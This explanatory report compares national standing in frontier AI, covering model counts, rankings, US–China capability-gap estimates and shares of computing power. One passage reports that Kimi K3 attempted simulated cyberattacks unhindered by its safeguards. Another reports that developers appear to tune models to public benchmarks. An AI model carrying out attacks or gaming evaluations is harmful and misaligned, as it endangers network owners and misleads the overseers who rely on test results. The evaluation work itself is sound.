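# Which countries lead in frontier AI: the United States, China, Europe and Russia compared

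## What does it mean for a country to lead in frontier AI?

The United States leads in frontier AI on most available measures, and China is a clear second. Europe and Russia are far behind in building frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. One common measure is the number of "notable" models, those that the research institute Epoch AI lists as historically significant, highly cited, widely used or state of the art. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists 50 such models for the United States in 2025, 30 for China and two for all of Europe. Russia is not among the seven places it lists. The ranking is fairly secure for frontier models, but the size of the gaps is much less certain because it depends on what one counts and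 how one assigns models to countries.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

A developer needs chips, researchers, data and a lot of money. According to Stanford HAI, leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for more than 100 days. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. About half of that is for processors and the rest is for other hardware and energy, so the figure excludes researchers' pay.

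Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Frontier developers seldom publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI does this in two ways for Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. The first uses the model's size and training data. The model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, the total is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The second uses the hardware. Training took 1.72 million chip-hours on chips rated at about 312 trillion operations a second, and if they ran at an assumed 40% of that speed, the total is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates agree to within a tenth, but only because Meta disclosed so much. Epoch AI warns in *AI Models* that even its "confident" records may be off by a factor of three,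 and its "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty.

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train one model. Analysts measure a stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated computing power as the whole mix. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, having grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022.

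An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, sometimes under a licence that limits commercial or other use. The usual alternative is an API, through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API.

### Inputs, outputs and use

Claims about which country leads in frontier AI often switch between the resources a country has, the AI it makes, and who uses that AI. A country's standing can differ across these three measures more than one might expect.

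The American lead in AI inputs is widest in capital. Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026), citing the AI Index, reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of more than 23 to 1. This ratio overstates the American lead because it leaves out much of the spending by Chinese state-backed funds. The United States also has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, and more computing power, though estimates of its share of computing power differ. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 American data centres, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but the number of data centres is a poor guide to the number of chips inside them.

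Outputs split the two leaders. The United States makes more notable models. China publishes more AI papers, collects more citations and receives more patents.

A country can lead in AI use because its models are widely used or because a large share of its people use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, against 33% for American developers. OpenRouter is a single service that passes requests on to many companies' models, so its figures leave out customers who buy directly from a developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses a broader sample, sorting download logs for 851,000 models on the Hugging Face hub from June 2020 to August 2025 by the developer's country. It covers only open models, and downloads are at best a proxy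 for use. For the share of people using AI tools, Infobae cites estimates by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute that put the United Arab Emirates first in the second half of 2025, at 64%, and France at 44%. The Emirates are not among the seven places on Stanford's list of model builders.

Outputs are the most direct evidence of who builds at the frontier, and inputs matter mainly as a guide to who can keep building. Heavy use of Chinese open-weight models is a form of influence, but people choose models for their price and licence as well as their ability.

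### Which country does a model belong to?

One could assign a model to a country by the developer's headquarters, the owner's nationality, where the researchers work, or where the chips are located. For most models, all four criteria point to the same country. They differ for a firm such as Google DeepMind, a British laboratory with an American owner. They would also differ if a Chinese company trained a model in a rented data centre in Malaysia, since the model would be Chinese by the first three criteria and Malaysian by the fourth.

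The published counts assign models to countries by versions of the headquarters and workplace rules, not by where the chips were. Epoch AI records the country of the organisation that developed the model. Stanford HAI starts from Epoch AI's data and credits a country whenever at least one author belongs to an institution based there. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) also uses the authors' institutions and can count one model for several countries. Dror Poleg, whose dashboard uses the same database, divides a multinational model's training compute equally among the countries involved. So a model by a Chinese university and an American company adds one to each country's total at Stanford, while Poleg gives each country half of the model's training compute.

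### Why two counts of 2025 disagree

Akimitsu's paper also counts models by country for 2025, but it puts China ahead of the United States, the reverse of Stanford's result. Of 164 models, Chinese organisations released 79 (48%) and American organisations 68 (41%). Both counts use data from Epoch AI. Stanford counted only 30 Chinese models, and double counting of joint models cannot explain a gap that large, so the two counts must differ in which models they include.

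Stanford HAI used the notable models in Epoch AI's database as it stood on 12 February 2026. To be notable, under Epoch AI's current criteria, a model must pass at least one of several tests:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance;
- a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.

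Epoch AI's staff can also add a model at their discretion. The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model to date. For example, if that model cost $300 million, a new one would need $3 million of training to qualify on cost alone.

Akimitsu calls the 164 "frontier models" but gives no rule for including them. He almost certainly counted what Epoch AI calls large-scale models. His yearly totals for 2022 to 2026 (30, 121, 168, 164 and 23) add up to 506, close to the 521 models that Epoch AI marks as possibly trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. He cannot have used Epoch AI's frontier category, which covers models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released (the top five, according to its guide to the database fields). The guide shows only 138 frontier models in the entire database, fewer than Akimitsu counts for 2025 alone.

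The threshold of 10²³ FLOP is fixed. Our World in Data estimates that reaching it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Llama 2-70B had already exceeded it about eight times over by mid-2023, and by 2025 a competent but unremarkable model could pass. China leads when every model above the threshold counts equally, while the United States leads when a model must also stand out in some way. Most likely, Chinese developers release more mid-sized models and American developers release more of those at the top.

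Timing could also explain the difference, since Akimitsu's figures date from July 2026, five months after Stanford's, and Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models. Stanford's count of notable models for 2025 also changed, and by November 2026 the web summary of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* gave 59 American and 35 Chinese models. Stanford gives no reason for the change, but late additions to the database would account for it. The ratio of American to Chinese models barely changed, from 1.67 to 1.69, so later data alone do not put China in front.

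The large-scale count may also be biased against the United States. It depends on knowing or estimating a model's training compute, and Our World in Data cautions that it may miss proprietary and secretive models. Stanford HAI names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose the details needed to estimate training compute. China's lead in this sample is also recent. As of September 2025, Epoch AI attributed over half of all known large-scale models to the United States and a quarter to China, with 45 from the European Union and 41 from the United Kingdom.

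Neither count is a count of frontier models. A country could release forty notable models in a year and have none among the world's five best.

### How concentrated is model building?

Economists measure how much a few players dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the players' squared percentage shares. If one country has everything, the index is 100², or 10,000, and if two countries have half each, it is 50² + 50², or 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized players that would produce the same score. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

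When models are grouped by the developer's nationality, Akimitsu puts the index at about 2,977 in 2023 and about 5,539 in 2026. This is equivalent to an even split among 3.4 countries in 2023 and 1.8 in 2026. When the same models are grouped by company, the index is only about 500. Many firms build large models, and nearly all of those firms are in two countries.

The 2026 figure of 5,539 covers 23 models through July, and Akimitsu marks it as provisional. If each model belongs to one country, that figure requires a split of 16, 6 and 1. Moving a single model from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 5,200. The last complete year, 2025, is a better guide. Shares of 48% and 41% put that year's index at 4,050 to 4,150, depending on how the other 17 models divide. That is still a large rise in two years. The index also doesn't show which country leads, since it would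 be the same if the American and Chinese shares were swapped.

### Composite rankings

Rankings of national AI strength combine many such measures into one score. The compiler converts each indicator to a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The best known is Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares 36 countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes an edition with 42 indicators in eight pillars and weights from a panel of experts. The weights are a matter of judgement, and Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool* lets users replace them with their own. According to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the next edition cut the indicators to 23 and the pillars to seven: research and development, responsible AI, economy, talent, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. At least two of these, public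 opinion and policy, have little to do with whether a country can build a frontier model.

In that later edition, which uses data for 2024, Infobae gives the United States 78.60 points out of 100, China 36.95 and India, in third place, 21.59. The scores below third place are closer together. Only 3.9 points separate the United Kingdom, fifth with 16.64, from Brazil, sixteenth with 12.74, and France and Germany lie between them.

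This is why weights matter so much. If a country scores 40 points higher on infrastructure than on public opinion, moving a tenth of the total weight from opinion to infrastructure raises its overall score by 0.1 × 40, or 4 points. That is enough to lift it from sixteenth place to fifth if the other countries' scores do not change. The same 4 points would not change the rank of the United States, which leads China by more than 41 points, or of China, which leads India by 15.

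TechRepublic's *Stanford Report* lists France sixth and Germany eighth in the earlier edition of Stanford's index. A year later they were thirteenth and fifteenth. Some of that fall may reflect the new year's data, but Stanford was also rebuilding the index, which probably explains part of it.

| Country | Vibrancy Tool, 2024 edition | Vibrancy Tool, 2024 data | FNTV index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
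| United States | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| France | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 6 |
| Russia | outside the top 10 | 28 | 22 |

The last column comes from an opinion piece, Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), and shows that a different design can change even which country comes first. China is first, Sweden third, Finland fifth and the United States tenth, with only 7.3 points separating first from tenth. An index that ranks Finland above the United States is no guide to who builds the strongest models, though it may capture something about national economies. The well-known Global AI Index from the British news site Tortoise Media is also less useful here, because its 2024 edition is too old. ICTT's *Информационно-аналитическая справка по отчету «Глобальный индекс ИИ 2024»*, a Russian-language digest of that edition,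 dates it to September 2024, before any of the models in the 2025 counts existed.

China's own official ranking also puts the United States first. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China compiles it with Peking University from 41 indicators for 46 countries. 刘 (2026) reported from the July 2026 launch, in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, that the United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49. China's score is therefore 77% of the American one, compared with 47% under Stanford's weights. By the institute's measure, the gap narrowed from 22.02 points in 2023 to 17.95 in 2025, partly because China did well on indicators such as open-source activity and patents per head. The institute also concedes that China has less computing power and fewer highly cited papers at the top AI conferences, and that the gap in venture capital is widening. A Chinese state institute has little reason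 to overstate the American lead, so its ranking is better evidence that the United States leads than of how large the lead is.

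## How far behind American models are Chinese ones?

By most estimates from late 2026, the best Chinese models are six to seven months behind the best American ones. Other published figures range from a few weeks to nine months, and some are percentages. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argued that every month counted because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China". The estimates differ mostly because people test different things and convert test scores into time in different ways.

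### Looking back and looking forward

The capability gap is the time separating two countries' best models, and there are two ways to measure it. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best model today. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to match the leader's best model today. Published estimates are normally backward-looking, because nobody can measure the forward-looking gap until the follower has matched that model.

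The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can differ widely. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Epoch AI gives it 150.0 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates each model's capability with a single score. The best Chinese model that day, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, has 144.8. American developers had passed that level on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, so the backward-looking gap was just under four months. The forward-looking gap was eight months, because China had no model above 150 until Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026.

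The difference comes from speed. If D is the distance between the two models in points, then roughly:

- backward-looking gap = D ÷ the leader's past pace
- forward-looking gap = D ÷ the follower's future pace

The gaps are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did over the same range of scores. American developers took less than four months to gain the 5.2 points between Qwen3 and GPT-5, while Chinese developers took eight.

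The backward-looking gap also depends a lot on the day it is measured. It grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, about seven months behind. The next day the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the gap fell to 4.4 months. A figure from the day of a big Chinese release will show a smaller gap than an average over the year.

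### The 2.7% figure

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. The 2.7% figure is probably the most misleading of the well-known numbers.

Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39.

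If one model leads another by d Elo points, its expected share of wins is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)). For d = 39 that is 0.556, so people should prefer the American answer about 56% of the time, leaving out ties.

The 2.7% figure is 39 divided by 1,464, but it doesn't meaningfully measure the American lead, because Elo scores have no natural zero and only the differences between them matter. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, its predictions would stay the same, but the lead would fall to 1.6%.

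The 56% figure can hide a large difference on hard problems, because many everyday questions are easy for both models and voters will often be choosing on style. Stanford HAI itself cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, which found that developers could test variants on Arena privately, and that training on Arena-style data raised scores on tests derived from Arena. The gap in Arena scores had nearly closed in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 trailed the leading American model by only 5 points, or about 51 votes in 100 for the American answer, but it had widened to 39 points by March 2026.

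Other percentages have similar problems. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, claimed "around 3 percent". If these are gaps in test scores, a model that answers 97% of questions correctly is only 2% behind one that answers 99%, although it makes three times as many mistakes. A small percentage can therefore hide a big difference on an easy test, and a large percentage can reflect a small difference on a very hard one. The falling percentages suggest that Chinese models improved on the tests in question during 2026, but we can't tell from them how far behind those models are.

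### Seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. When students sit different exams, their raw marks aren't comparable, because 60% on a hard exam may be better than 80% on an easy one. But if the exams share some questions, the method can estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, by choosing the values that best fit all the results. The ECI treats models as the students and benchmarks as the exams.

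The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and therefore reports the gap between the countries in months rather than points.

For each day, its researchers take the best Chinese score and find the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025 the gap averaged seven months. It was never below four, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4. Every model that led the index over those three years was American. The same was true in Epoch AI's update of September 2026, in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made all 13 of the models that had set a new record since September 2024. ("American" here includes Google DeepMind, despite its British base.)

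Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones between January and May 2026, and the lag it found depended on how strictly it defined "caught up". This is close to a comparison of the two countries, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled data. If an open-weight model only had to beat the closed one in at least 5% of those runs, the lag was four months. If its best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag was six months.

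The true gap may be larger than the ECI implies. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes a financial incentive to do this, since a high place on a well-known index directly affects these companies' share prices and helps them raise capital. It also says that many laboratories routinely buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind, so the problem isn't uniquely Chinese.

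The other reason is that outsiders date models by public release. American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article adds two months to the American lead to account for this. That figure is a personal estimate, but it seems right to adjust in that direction.

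### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed about as well as GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a gap of about two months.

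CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and a simple form of item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI weighted the fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. The last column below applies this weighting to the nine benchmarks.

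| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 20% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% | 10% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 10% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% | 10% |
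| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 6.7% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 6.7% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 6.7% |

On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The scale works like Arena's, so a 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The gap was much smaller on Arena a month or so earlier, where the split was 56 to 44. Arena measures people's preferences, while CAISI's test measures solved tasks, which are a better guide to frontier capability.

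The main objection to the eight-month estimate is that it depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. In the table, V4 Pro is within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, and 33 to 39 points behind on the other three. Those three carry half the weight, because cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. Giving more weight to mathematics and science would make the gap smaller. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.

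Two of the three benchmarks with large gaps, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are not public, so outsiders cannot check the questions. CAISI built PortBench and is part of a government that is competing with China, so its tests deserve as much suspicion as DeepSeek's.

In CAISI's favour, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in its setup. Private questions are harder to train for, so a gap that appears mainly on unfamiliar tests should be taken seriously.

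Epoch AI's independent index, the ECI, mostly supports CAISI's estimate. V4 Pro scores 149.2, just under GPT-5's 150, but two other Chinese models released that month score slightly higher, Kimi K2.6 at 151.0 and GLM-5.1 at 150.9. Under Epoch AI's dating rule, V4 Pro was 6.5 months behind when it came out, and China's best model was about five months behind. So CAISI was probably right about DeepSeek, but its estimate of eight months was somewhat too long for China as a whole.

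CAISI found a smaller gap two months later. It judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had claimed a coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were only two months and three weeks old, respectively. These findings could both be true, because Z.ai's claim covered only coding, while CAISI averaged results across five subjects. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps.

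### Kimi K3 and cyberattacks

Kimi K3 was the strongest Chinese model on the ECI through mid-August 2026, and it did well on many tests of office work. It was much further behind American models in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. The early stages include reaching the faulty code and making it crash. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41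 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

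These results are preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wide. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For ordinary users, the gap between the models may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

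The zero out of 41 is still hard to dismiss. A model can earn partial credit throughout the chain and fail every time at the step that makes an attack dangerous. An average score of 32% doesn't show this, and neither would any single number for the gap. Even so, Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten attempts, which was enough for the institutes to conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access.

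### One model, several gaps

Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of benchmark matters, because several groups measured it at about the same time.

The smallest estimate of the gap comes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points at its release on 16 July and called it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, which had 56. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, which puts Kimi K3 about seven weeks behind on this index.

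Kimi K3 scores 157.3 on the ECI. The most recent American record holder it outscored is GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), which OpenAI released on 5 February. Measured from that date, the gap is 5.3 months. Opus 4.8 has a closer score, 157.7, but it never held the American record.

The estimates differ partly because they count from different dates. Both counts above start when the matched American model was released. Epoch AI starts later, on the day American developers surpassed the Chinese score. By that rule, the ECI gap is the 4.4 months given earlier, and the gap on the Artificial Analysis index is five weeks, because Anthropic released the higher-scoring Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Under either rule, the gaps on the two benchmarks differ by more than three months.

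The most likely reason is that the tests reward different skills. Kimi K3 was very near the frontier in office work but far behind it in hacking. Much of the Artificial Analysis index consists of practical, multi-step office tasks, which Kimi K3 is unusually good at. It took first place on AutomationBench-AA, one of the index's components. This strength didn't come only from training to public tests. On AA-Briefcase, a fully private benchmark of office work, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a score of 1,543, second only to Claude Fable 5's 1,574. So Epoch AI's warning about private benchmarks may hold on average, but not in every case.

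The measured gap can change while the models stay the same. In August, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and Kimi K3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. After Artificial Analysis revised its tests, the scores were 51 and 44, according to its *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, so Claude's lead grew from three points to seven. The newer tests are harder and seem to separate the models better, but comparing the August scores with the autumn ones would show a widening gap that came entirely from the revision.

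### Where things stood at the end of 2026

On 27 November 2026, the Artificial Analysis index scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, a lead of 18 points, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). In July, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by three points. Artificial Analysis changed its method again between the two dates, so the leads are not comparable and the wider gap does not show that Chinese models fell further behind.

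Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, avoids this problem by using one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. For each open-weight model, he looks up when a closed model first scored as high. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his project, gives 368 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days because a month had passed without a better open-weight model.

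| Estimate, late 2026 | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by Ahmed | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, reported by Ahmed | Chinese and American models | 3 to 6 months |
| 80,000 Hours | best models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| ChinaTalk | best public models | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk, with unreleased models | best models, including internal ones | 8 to 9 months |
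| Raschka, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 months |

These six estimates are not all independent. ChinaTalk relies largely on Epoch AI's work, and 80,000 Hours may too, since its figure is similar. Epoch AI's estimate is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was probably not China's best model by then, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had come out after it. Raschka's estimate of three months is probably too short for overall capability, because the Artificial Analysis tests have favoured the Kimi models. Six months is a reasonable central guess for the gap between publicly released models, and perhaps eight months if the models American companies keep in-house are counted.

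Up to the summer of 2026, the gap between Chinese and American models was, if anything, narrowing. Epoch AI's scores and release dates give the forward-looking gap: Chinese developers took nine months to pass o3, eight to pass GPT-5, six to pass Gemini 3 Pro, seven to pass GPT-5.2 Pro and a little over five to pass GPT-5.3 Codex. Each score has a margin of error of a few points, so the exact order means little, but there is no sign that China fell further behind over that period. The autumn estimates of six to seven months are higher than the 4.4 months of mid-July, but almost exactly match the average for 2023 to 2025. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models stayed months behind in evaluations throughout the past year, while commentators kept describing China as catching up.

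Ahmed reports that the gap may grow to nine months as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The scores from November and December don't yet confirm this forecast.

If Chinese models stay the same number of months behind while American models improve faster, the gap in ability grows. American models improved by about 6 ECI points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and by about 14 points a year afterwards. A model seven months behind was 3.5 points behind at the old pace and is about 8 points behind at the new one, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

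## Which countries hold the computing power?

The United States holds close to three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, and China most likely holds about a tenth. Published estimates of China's share range from 5% to 39%, mostly because they count different things at different times.

| What the estimate counts | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | 15% | about 75% |
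| Chips, by owner | end of 2025 | about 5% | – |
| Chips, by country of delivery | 2022 to October 2026 | about 10% | 72% |
| Electrical power of chips, by owner | around the end of 2025 | about 11% | – |
| "Intelligent computing capacity", in a Chinese white paper | uncertain | 39% | 31% |

### Clusters, owners and customs records

Epoch AI keeps a database of GPU clusters, which are groups of AI chips that work together as one system. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of these clusters' combined performance and China had 15%.

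The database includes only clusters that someone has found. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure. China's true share was not necessarily above 15%, though, because it also depends on how many clusters are missing elsewhere, and American companies don't announce everything they build either. A cluster's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the database, notes that customers can use many of these systems remotely through cloud services.

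Estimates based on chip sales can include chips in hidden clusters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how much computing power vendors such as Nvidia and AMD have sold, mainly from their revenue. It then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. To add up different chips, it converts them to H100-equivalents, normally using their rated speed at 8-bit precision. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

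By this method, Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which relies on Epoch AI's ownership data and is part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. Chinese developers can almost certainly use more than this, because the figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world's stock. Rented chips count towards the cloud company that owns them.

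Timing explains some of the fall from 15% to 5%, because the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If a country with 15% of the stock only doubled its holdings that year, its share would drop to 10%.

A third approach uses customs records, which track chips to a country regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's figure should include some of the smuggled chips missing from the ownership count. Adding 3% for smuggling to the ownership count's 5% gives 8%, and the rest of the difference could easily come from the later date or from errors in either estimate. Customs officials record goods and their value rather than computing power, so the conversion takes a lot of guesswork.

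None of these three methods counts the chips China rents abroad as China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include them. One of its writers added up all the chips China had bought, smuggled or made, plus those it could use remotely. Another worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and serve China's models. Working separately, both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, so 2.8 million would be 14% of the total, or less if ChinaTalk's number describes a later date. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

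About a tenth is therefore a sensible estimate of the share of computing power inside China. Chinese companies can probably use somewhat more, because they also rent chips abroad.

### Why China's share is larger in gigawatts

Analysts often measure AI capacity in gigawatts because data-centre companies announce their plans that way. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% when measured in gigawatts, more than double its share in H100-equivalents, although both figures describe the same chips. Chinese hardware needs more electricity for the same amount of computing, so measuring in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing capacity.

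Suppose a country has a share s of the world's computing power, and its chips draw r times as much electricity per operation as everyone else's. Its share of the power is then:

r × s ÷ (r × s + 1 − s)

If Chinese-owned chips provide 5% of computing (s) and draw as much power per unit of computing as other chips (r = 1), they also draw 5% of the power. If they draw 2.5 times as much per unit (r = 2.5), their share of power is 0.125 ÷ 1.075, or 11.6%. The two published shares therefore imply a ratio of about 2.5.

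A rough comparison suggests that Huawei's chips need about twice as much power as the chips OpenAI uses to provide the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. The site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI ended 2025 with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts (GW), or 1.1 kilowatts each. OpenAI's power figure is for whole data centres, which normally includes cooling, so the real difference between the chips is probably bigger.

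The 10% from customs records and the 11% in gigawatts are both higher than 5%, but for different reasons, so they don't support each other. The customs figure is higher because it counts chips where they end up, and the gigawatt figure is higher because Chinese chips are inefficient. Adding smuggled chips to the gigawatt figure would raise it further.

Gigawatts are a bad way to compare China's computing power with that of Europe or the United States. They distort comparisons between Europe and the United States very little, because both use the same kinds of chips, and they are still useful for planning power grids.

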